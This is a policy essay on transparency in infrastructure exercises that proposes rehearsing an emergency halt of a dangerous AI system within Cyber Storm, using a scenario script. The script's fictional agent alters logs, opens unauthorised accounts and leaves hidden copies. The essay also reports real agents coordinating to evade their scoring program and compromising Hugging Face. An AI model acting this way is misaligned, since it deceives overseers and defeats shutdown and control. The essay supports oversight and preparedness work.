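| Exercise | What the organiser publishes | What outsiders rarely see |
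|---|---|---|
| GridEx | A report with the scenario, survey results and recommendations | How any one utility did |
| Cyber Storm | A report with findings, recommendations and a list of participants | Which organisation had which problem |
| Locked Shields | The leading teams | Scores by category, and which attacks succeeded |
| Quantum Dawn | A short summary, sometimes with poll results | How long decisions took |
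| SIMEX | A short report in 2018, but only an announcement without findings in 2024 | Most results since 2018 |

CISA is fairly open by comparison. It based its Cyber Storm IX report on observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefs and two meetings after play, and collected all the recommendations in one list. But it often describes problems with phrases such as "many customers", so a reader can't tell whether five or fifty organisations misunderstood their cloud contracts.

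Organisers may also find some weaknesses easier to publish than others. NERC was frank about drones in its GridEx VIII report, as Utility Dive reported, and the publicity helped its case for clearer government rules. A utility that had failed to isolate its own control network would not benefit in this way from disclosing it. The published weaknesses are therefore probably more often ones that somebody else has to fix.

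### What NERC could not see in GridEx VII

NERC's public report on GridEx VII is one of the fullest for any of these exercises, but NERC could not observe distributed play and relied heavily on a survey afterwards. Of the 252 participating organisations, 82 replied.

The finding that 7 percent of respondents worked with water utilities therefore rests on about six organisations, if everyone answered that question. The true share could be anywhere from about 2 percent, if none of the 170 organisations that didn't respond worked with water utilities, to 70 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't narrow the range much without making an assumption about the organisations that didn't respond.

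The number of players is even less certain. The figure in NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, "more than 15,000", is an estimate. NERC took the average from 70 survey responses, about 61 players per organisation, and multiplied it by all 252 organisations to get 15,487.

This works only if the other 182 organisations were about as large as the 70. They may well have been smaller, because a utility with a full-time exercise planner is more likely to send back a survey. Suppose they averaged 20 players each:

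- The 70 organisations that gave a number had about 4,300 players.
- The other 182 would have had 182 × 20 = 3,640.
- The total would be about **7,900**, roughly half the published figure.

The assumed average of 20 is not extreme. For GridEx IV in 2017, NERC counted about 6,500 registered individuals from 450 organisations, or 14 each. The organisations that stayed in the exercise until 2023 may really have involved four times as many people, but much of the growth may instead have come from the change in method. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* said in its subheading that individual participation had grown while fewer organisations took part. That may be true, but an estimate like this one is weak evidence for it. NERC could avoid the problem by asking every local planner for a headcount on the last day.

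The report also contains two different attendance figures for the executive tabletop, probably by mistake. Readers could notice this only because NERC published the report.

### When every objective is a success

Organisers who assess their own exercise can also set objectives that are easy to meet. In NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018), the organisers marked all six of their objectives as achieved. One was to engage other sectors that the grid depends on, and the more than 450 participating organisations included four gas utilities, five water utilities and two telecoms companies. Another was to improve communication, although many organisations had found that their employees did not know about their backup channels or were unfamiliar with them.

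Finding such a gap is a good result for an exercise, so the mark is defensible if the objective was to give people practice. But it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that utilities could communicate in an emergency. To its credit, NERC also printed the less flattering figures. For instance, 22 percent of respondents said the exercise had not given utilities an effective opportunity to practise communicating with outside bodies such as the police. Readers of the full report can therefore dispute the marks, which they could not have done from a one-page summary showing only six successes.

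### Reasons for keeping results private

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that a report on weaknesses can help an attacker. In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* described a private study by the energy regulator FERC of how sabotage at a handful of sites could cause a long and widespread blackout. FERC had shared the study with Congress, the White House and industry officials. Its acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, called the article "highly irresponsible", according to T&D World's *Security in the Sights* (2023). The newspaper did not print the list of critical substations. The article may still have encouraged somebody to look for them, but the list would have been far more useful to a saboteur.

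Organisers also want players to speak freely. A control-room manager who expects to read about a mistake in the newspaper may avoid trying anything difficult. Players also worry about regulators, so NERC promised before GridEx IV that it would take no enforcement action related to participation. NERC still published a report, which shows that organisers can protect individual players without keeping the overall results secret.

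Companies also worry about lawsuits over what they admit in an exercise. In the United States, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department accepts the information for protection, the act exempts it from public records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits. This makes companies more willing to share, but the protection covers only what they submitted, so the department can still publish a general finding that doesn't identify them.

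Secrecy also keeps lessons from people in other sectors who could use them. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, told its members about the low level of coordination with water utilities in GridEx VII, which it could do easily because the report was public. A hospital or port that wants to know how British banks fared in SIMEX 24 can read only an announcement.

### What came out about Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

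Two pandemic exercises show what can happen when a government withholds an exercise report and the rehearsed emergency then occurs. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic in October 2016, involved more than 950 people, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020). The health agency's report listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic.

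The report was still unpublished when Covid-19 reached Britain. Four public bodies refused requests for it. In April 2020 Moosa Qureshi, a National Health Service doctor, went to court to force its release, as Dyer reported in the *BMJ*. *The Sun* described a leaked copy on 28 April, and *The Guardian* put the report on its website on 7 May.

A week later, a senior health official advised ministers on what to do next. Dodds (2020), in *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, gave four arguments for caution:

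1. Ministers and officials need privacy while they turn lessons into policy.
2. Details of extreme measures for a flu pandemic might confuse or frighten people during a different one.
3. Publication could bring pressure to release other exercise reports, and make future exercises less frank.
4. The press coverage would be bad.

Dodds suggested a way to reduce each risk and recommended releasing everything. Government lawyers had estimated a 50 to 70 percent chance of losing an appeal over the refusal.

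The first argument is reasonable for a few months, but by then three and a half years had passed and some of the work was still unfinished. If unfinished work justifies secrecy, a department that acts slowly can keep its report private for longer. The argument about frankness is also weaker than it looks, because every participant had already received the full report with its annexes. Dodds acknowledged that the fourth argument was not a valid consideration under freedom of information law.

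The government published the report on 20 October 2020, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020). Qureshi and the journalist Tommy Greene objected that it was identical to the leaked version and left out the full findings, according to Leigh Day's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020). The department said in answer to a parliamentary question that the report was complete, as Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* records. Qureshi later dropped the case. Releasing the report earlier might have avoided some of the suspicion that it was incomplete.

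*The Sun* also pointed out that Cygnus had not explored contact tracing or how much protective equipment the country would need. Dodds replied that contact tracing was not part of the plan for the peak of a flu pandemic. This is a fair defence, but it means Cygnus could reveal little about whether Britain was ready for a virus that called for contact tracing. If the report had been public in 2017, an epidemiologist might have raised the point in time for another exercise.

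The American exercise Crimson Contagion had a similar history. It ended in August 2019 and simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Players were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble working out how to request supplies. The exercise also showed that American factories could not quickly make enough masks. *The New York Times* published a draft report, marked as not for disclosure, in March 2020, and the final version was later released through a records request. Twelve states had taken part, and the other 38 could have used the findings in January 2020, when masks were easier to buy, though it is hard to say how many would have acted on them.

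These cases are good evidence that secrecy can hide unfinished work and delay useful warnings. They are weaker evidence that publication is safe because, unlike a virus, a hostile state can read a report and change its plans, and a dangerous AI system with internet access might do the same.

### Publishing results without the technical detail

Organisers could publish how long the response took, which objectives the players missed, and what has happened to each correction since. This would let outsiders judge an exercise without showing anyone how to attack the participants. In her FedScoop article, Hsu recommends recording how long decisions take and how the response affects the service. She also wants reports to make clear which systems the exercise tested and what was out of scope, information that would have helped readers of the Cygnus report.

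The participants would first need to agree on what counts as success. As Hsu points out, one team may count an alert as a success while another expects someone to have contained the threat. An entry for an AI halt exercise might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Objective:** stop all the AI services named in the order within 60 minutes.
- **Result:** missed. Of 40 companies, 29 met the deadline. The median time was 44 minutes and the slowest was 3 hours 10 minutes.
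- **Main cause:** night staff could not reach anyone with the authority to approve the shutdown.
- **Correction:** each company names a deputy for every shift. So far 34 have done so, and a retest is due in May.

A legislator could use this entry to ask why six companies had not named a deputy. An attacker would learn that shutdowns can be slow at night, but could probably have guessed that already. If organisers thought even this would help attackers too much, they could delay publication for six months while the companies fixed the problem. They should set the publication date in advance, or unfinished work could again become a reason to wait.

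Organisers who expect to publish missed objectives may be tempted to set easier ones. Announcing the objectives and pass marks before the exercise would make easy objectives more obvious, but it would also let players prepare for the test. Organisers should be able to prevent most such preparation by announcing that there will be a time limit and revealing the scenario only during play.

Some results will always be too sensitive to publish. Michael Gove, the minister responsible for the Cabinet Office, wanted members of parliament to have secure access to the Cygnus report if the government decided not to publish it. Legislators or independent auditors could get similar access to the full report on an AI halt exercise and say publicly whether the published version was fair.

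### What an AI halt rehearsal could release

All three kinds of result could be public after an AI halt rehearsal, with some limits. Other results would need more care.

| Result | Release to the public? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Times to confirm the order and stop the systems | Yes | Totals for groups of companies |
| Objectives missed | Yes | Delay any that reveal a weakness still open to attack |
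| Status of corrections | Yes | Say what is finished, late or retested, without describing the defences |
| Essential services that failed without AI | In part | Name the sector but not the hospital or utility |
| A method that kept a system running despite the order | No | Share it with the companies that have to close the gap |
| Codes, emergency numbers and ways of checking an order | No | An impostor could use them to fake an order or a cancellation |

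The response times of the largest AI companies are the hardest to report anonymously, because there are so few of them. If three took part and organisers reported that one had missed the deadline, journalists would soon try to find out which. Combining their results with those of 40 cloud companies would protect them, but would also hide some of the most important times in the exercise.

The companies could agree before the exercise to let the organisers publish, by name, how long each took to stop its models. They might refuse, particularly if they expected to do badly. In that case, the organisers could give the named results to legislators in private and let each company decide whether to publish its own. A company that stopped its models in 20 minutes would have a good reason to publish, and its customers could then ask the other companies how long they took.

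## How an emergency AI halt could be written into an existing exercise

Published proposals for stopping dangerous AI systems are mostly about who should have the power to do it and what technology they would need, and less about rehearsal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers write procedures for escalating an emergency and test them in regular training exercises. A developer that did this would learn whether its engineers could stop a model, but not whether its customers could manage without it.

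The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that one Democrat and one Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. It would not require them to practise, so a company could comply with a procedure that its night-shift staff had never tried. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post from November 2026, makes a similar criticism of newer proposals from California and Congress.

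Exercise planners would have to draft some of the halt procedure themselves before they could test it, because existing rules leave out much of what they would need. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

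In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures such as tracking AI chips and finding the machines on which a rogue system is running. They judge that governments could already monitor or restrict AI work at the data-centre level, but that chips able to enforce limits by themselves are far from ready. An exercise script for the next few years should therefore rely on people at data centres rather than switches inside chips.

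Planners also have to decide what kind of danger to simulate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as trading programs that trigger each other, from cases in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. An automatic cut-off that resets quickly may be enough for an accident, but an AI that resists may have left hidden copies, so officials would need to find and remove any copies before restarting anything.

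*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* supports rehearsing the whole sequence. In its most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities assessed had no substitute, so a gap in any one could make the response fail. The ratings are provisional, because the researchers assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities and gave each at most two ratings. But even a successful shutdown would achieve little if nobody had recognised the warning, or if somebody restarted the system too early.

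### From one model to every sector

An order to "halt AI" could mean at least four different things.

| What stops | Who has to act | What else stops | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Its developer and the cloud companies that host it | Customers' software built on that model | Copies are running on other machines |
| One company's AI services | The developer and its resellers | Products that use the company's safe models | Customers switch to a rival with the same weakness |
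| A data centre | Its operator | Unrelated services, such as a bank's payroll | The AI has already moved elsewhere |
| AI use across several sectors | Thousands of organisations | Fraud checks, forecasts and much else | Nobody has a full list of users or an agreed definition of AI |

The closest real case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block a known way around Fable 5's safeguards.

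This case shows that a small halt can work quickly when the developer controls the model and obeys the order, and that an order can stop more than its text requires. Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who also lost access. Exercise planners could ask these organisations how they coped without it and base some injects on the answers.

If the developer cannot or will not act, the remaining options are cruder. Colgan and colleagues order them from monitoring to cutting off the electricity. In between, officials can revoke the system's passwords, shut down the model, close the data centre or cut its network connections. Cutting the power is the least precise step and may not work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. Planners should start with the developer and use the cruder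 steps only if the scenario gives players a reason to.

Openly released models, like the rival model in the FlowGPT exercise, are much harder to stop, because their developer has no account to suspend and often does not know who has a copy. A central order can still reach the large companies that host them. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same open model, 800 of them on machines rented from four cloud companies. Four orders might stop those 800 copies, if the cloud companies can tell which rented machines are running the model. The other 200 organisations would each need a separate order, and anyone who wanted to keep a copy could put it on a portable drive.

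*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a dangerous system make that system harder to interrupt. Hospitals and utilities should therefore use a different model or a manual procedure as their backup.

### Legal powers in the United States, the European Union and Britain

In the United States, no federal law specifically lets an official stop an AI system. The June 2026 order used export controls, and the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose because Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify its foreign users. According to Perez, an executive order from the same month recognises the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may halt an agent.

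State AI laws mainly require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). These reports could alert officials that a halt may be needed, but they would not give officials the authority to order one.

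The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime.

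The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. A small firm hosting an openly released model would probably fall outside it. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about 15 percent for one that earns $50 billion a year, so the largest companies might find it cheaper to refuse.

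In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar. This duty applies to the design of each system and doesn't give anyone a button for all of them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That power could support a halt, but it is part of market supervision, which may be too slow when an order is needed within hours. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days under the EU's voluntary code of practice. The most urgent decisions in a halt would have to be made before then.

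In Britain, the member of parliament Alex Sobel told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers gain last-resort powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The text appears in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and backed the amendment. Members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

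The government rejected the idea that month. On 19 October it put forward its own amendment on AI security incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Inspectors might find evidence that justified a halt, but someone would still need the power to order it.

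An exercise cannot settle these legal questions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Legislators have to answer these questions, but they might do it better after watching officials try to write an order under current law.

### Choosing a host

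Each of the existing exercises could test a different part of a halt.

| Exercise | What it could test best | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx | Whether hundreds of utilities receive the order and keep the power on without AI tools | Hospitals, banks and most AI companies |
| Cyber Storm | Whether one order can get through many sectors and federal agencies | How common a problem is within any one sector |
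| Locked Shields | How long engineers take to stop AI services on working computers | Legal authority and real customers |
| SIMEX or another financial exercise | Who decides to stop a shared service, and when to restart it | Effects outside finance |

Cyber Storm is the best exercise for rehearsing a full halt sequence. It already brings together hospitals, banks, utilities and cloud companies. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, CISA, which runs the exercise, would handle the government's side of a shutdown order, including checking that the company had obeyed. But Cyber Storm has serious weaknesses. It includes only a few organisations from each sector, CISA has lost many staff, and earlier editions ran out of time before the government's response was complete.

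Timing is also a problem, because the eleventh Cyber Storm might not take place until 2028. GridEx IX, in November 2027, could test a small part of the script sooner. Two or three optional injects about losing an AI forecasting tool would show whether utilities can follow the material, and would add little work for their local planners. Locked Shields could provide measured shutdown times, which Cyber Storm's controllers could use to make their simulated cloud companies more realistic.

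### A two-day script

The illustrative script below would fill two of Cyber Storm's three days. Halden, an invented AI company, sells an agent called Corvus that does office work for hospitals, banks and utilities. Forty companies host or resell Corvus. The halt order covers only Corvus.

| No. | Time | Recipient | Inject | Expected action | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:00 | Halden's duty manager | Copies of Corvus have broken into two customers' suppliers and opened accounts that nobody authorised | Alert CISA and close the accounts | Minutes until CISA knows |
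| 2 | 09:45 | CISA and outside experts | Halden blames careless instructions from a customer; a government laboratory says Corvus altered its logs | Agree what is known and set a deadline for a decision | Time until they set the deadline |
| 3 | 10:30 | Senior officials | A third supplier reports a break-in | Choose between waiting, restricting Corvus and halting it, and state the legal basis | Time to decide |
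| 4 | 11:30 | Duty desks at all 40 companies | A signed order to halt Corvus within 60 minutes | Check the order and have a named person confirm it | Share of companies reached |
| 5 | 11:45 | Halden and the cloud companies | Customers ask for exemptions as the shutdown begins | Stop Corvus, keep its records and pass requests to officials | Time to stop |
| 6 | 13:00 | Hospitals | The tool that summarises patients' notes has gone | Call in extra staff and read the notes by hand | Delay for urgent patients |
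| 7 | 13:15 | Banks | Fraud alerts pile up without Corvus to sort them | Return to older rules and review large payments first | Share of payments made on time |
| 8 | 13:30 | Utilities | The forecast of evening solar power is missing | Use an older forecasting method and schedule spare generation | Whether enough spare generation is ready by 17:00 |
| 9 | 14:30 | Security teams in every sector | Criminals attack while the teams' AI log reader is off | Search the logs by hand and warn other companies | Time to find the intruder |
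| 10 | 15:30 | Senior officials | A cloud company refuses the order, calling it unlawful | Reply with the legal basis and choose the next step | Time to reply, and copies still running |
| 11 | Day 2, 09:00 | All 40 companies | A message with an invalid signature says the halt is over | Keep Corvus off and report the message | Number of companies that restart it |
| 12 | 10:30 | Halden, officials and hospitals | Halden presents a repair and asks to restart | Check the evidence, then restart a few hospitals first | Restart criteria met |

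The second inject should be difficult. If the experts' evidence obviously outweighs Halden's, officials will only learn that they can recognise an obvious answer. Observers could ask officials to rate the danger after each of the first three injects, on the 0-to-5 scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026). Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, while level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. Three break-ins with disputed signs of concealment fall between these levels, so disagreement among the officials' ratings would be informative.

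The operators should receive the halt order at 11:30 whatever the senior officials decide, because hundreds of people at hospitals and banks cannot wait for a committee that may talk until evening. Controllers would record the committee's real decision separately.

Controllers should also play a company that refuses the halt order, because a real cloud company would be reluctant to volunteer for that role in front of its regulators, and its lawyers might not let it improvise. Real companies should still be free to object to the order for their own reasons.

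The scenario skips ten days between the first and second days of the exercise. By then, hospital staff would be tired, banks would have a backlog and Halden would be losing money, so the pressure to restart would be stronger. Controllers could hold one contingency inject for the afternoon, to be used if officials approve a restart without asking whether Halden has found every copy. In this inject, one of the unauthorised accounts becomes active again.

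### Five measures

Planners should define five measures, and a pass mark for each, before the exercise.

- **Time to decide** runs from the moment an official receives the first warning until someone records a decision. A decision not to halt also counts. Observers should note what evidence the officials had, because a quick decision can still be a bad one.
- **Share of operators reached** is the number of companies where a named person confirmed the order within 30 minutes, divided by the number that should have received it.
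- **Time to stop** runs from the arrival of the order until the last copy under a company's control stops answering. Organisers should publish the slowest time as well as the median.
- **Services kept running** is the share of essential services that stayed above a minimum their operators had set in advance.
- **Restart criteria met** is the number of agreed conditions that the evidence supported before each stage of the restart.

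The second measure will be too high if the list of companies is incomplete. If 36 of the 40 listed companies confirm, the result is 90 percent. But if ten unlisted companies also resell Corvus, the true share is 36 out of 50, or 72 percent. Controllers should include a few unlisted resellers in the scenario without telling the officials, since an incomplete list is a likely problem in a real halt.

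An average can also hide the most important result in the fourth measure, so the report should list every service that failed. For example, if 29 of 30 services stay above their minimum, a score of 97 percent would not show that the one that failed was an ambulance dispatch line.

Officials might allow a restart only once Halden has accounted for all known copies and closed the unauthorised accounts, outside testers can no longer reproduce the behaviour, and everyone involved has checked that they can stop Corvus again. Restarting with any of these four conditions unmet should count as a failure even if nothing goes wrong in the scenario, because the players would just have been lucky. Meeting all four would not prove that Corvus was safe, but officials would at least know what they were relying on.

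### Companies that would have to join

AI developers and the companies that host their models would need to take part as full players. In Cyber Storm IX, cloud providers' staff sat in the simulation cell and answered questions. In a halt, these companies would receive the order, so their own duty managers, engineers and lawyers should respond to it in the exercise. The exercise would also need data-centre operators, resellers and independent experts who can test a model.

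Engineers and lawyers should both take part from the start. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for AI agents and mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms. The figures depend on which incidents people had recorded and how the models classified them, but they suggest that an exercise with only lawyers would overlook many problems.

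These companies could be harder to recruit than utilities, because AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war. Companies can volunteer for Cyber Storm without the designation, so organisers need not wait for that dispute to end.

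AI developers may want something in return for taking part. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, promoting the AI Kill Switch Act in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argued that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. But customers might also worry about a supplier whose service can be shut off within an hour. An exercise could address that worry by showing which services would be restored first.

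### Protecting real systems and the script

Nobody should stop a real service during the exercise. Every message should begin with the word "exercise", and organisers should sign practice orders with a key that no real shutdown system accepts. They should send the orders through a closed exercise system, because an AI assistant sorting a company's ordinary email might treat a convincing order as genuine. Each company also needs a telephone number for reporting a real emergency and a code word that stops the exercise immediately.

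Companies that want a more realistic test could shut down a spare model copy that no customers use. Engineers would have to find the right permissions and run the actual commands. The shutdown would still be faster than a real halt, since nobody would be calling to ask for an exemption.

The script also needs protection from the models it concerns. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate with each other and began trying to evade the program that scored them. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Most models would have no reason to look for an exercise script, but a model that found one could learn whom officials would call and which backup channels they would use.

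Reasonable precautions take little effort. Planners can write the master scenario event list on computers without AI assistants, and keep the contact numbers and codes on paper. They should tell players not to paste injects into a chatbot, because that would reveal the script and the chatbot might also write the player's answer. Observers should record answers and times on machines that the participating models cannot reach. Planners can still use other software, as long as they know which programs send their documents to a model.

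### Objections to rehearsing a halt

Anthropic's two models show that a narrow halt is possible, and the script covers a similar case, so a halt is worth practising. Halting an AI that has spread to personal computers around the world may be impossible. Barnett and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could technically shut down such a system. An exercise could also find out where the limit lies. If cloud companies cannot identify copies of Corvus on rented machines, it would be better to know this before an emergency.

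The British government made a more specific version of this objection, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong argument against relying on a national halt to stop a worldwide danger, but it is weaker when the dangerous copies are running in British data centres and attacking British hospitals.

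Another country's halt could also affect Britain. After the American order in June, a parliamentary committee warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). A government that never intended to order a halt would therefore still have good reason to rehearse injects 6 to 9, in which operators have to work without their usual AI tools.

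A halt could also do more harm than the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that the most drastic measures could break supply chains and cut power to life-support equipment. This is a reason to rehearse a narrow halt first and to let officials choose milder steps. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version. Measuring the harm from each option in an exercise would help officials compare them, although a simulated hospital can only roughly show what would happen to patients.

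Rehearsal may make officials too willing to order a halt. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know that society can cope with it. He regards this as an advantage, but officials could also come to treat a halt as routine. It would help to include a version of the scenario in which the evidence proves wrong after the order, because officials would then have to explain to hospitals and banks why they had switched off a harmless tool.

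The worry about false assurance is harder to answer. A two-day exercise with one fictional agent and 40 companies could produce a reassuring headline about national readiness for rogue AI. The organisers could reduce this risk by stating which kinds of halt they did not test and by labelling shutdown times as estimates unless someone ran the shutdown commands. They should also follow up with unannounced calls to duty desks and tests on spare copies of the systems. If they will not do this, the objection is probably right, and they would do better to test one small part properly.

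The planners of a separate exercise could choose the players, allow a week for the restart and limit sensitive evidence to people with security clearance. But they would also have to persuade hundreds of busy organisations to attend another exercise. A sensible compromise is a small, private exercise for officials and AI companies on the first three injects, followed by Cyber Storm for the order and its effects. If the host exercise has only an hour or two for a halt, a separate exercise would be better from the start.

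Sponsors may refuse to include an AI halt in the exercise. A government that opposes shutdown powers may not want its own exercise to suggest a need for them, and an AI company may not want its customers to think about losing its product. Planners could instead propose a scenario in which a major AI supplier is unavailable for ten days and nobody is allowed to restart its services. Hospitals, banks and utilities could still practise most of what they would need to do in a halt. Participants would not practise deciding on a halt, ordering it or handling a refusal to comply, and planners should state this clearly in the exercise report.
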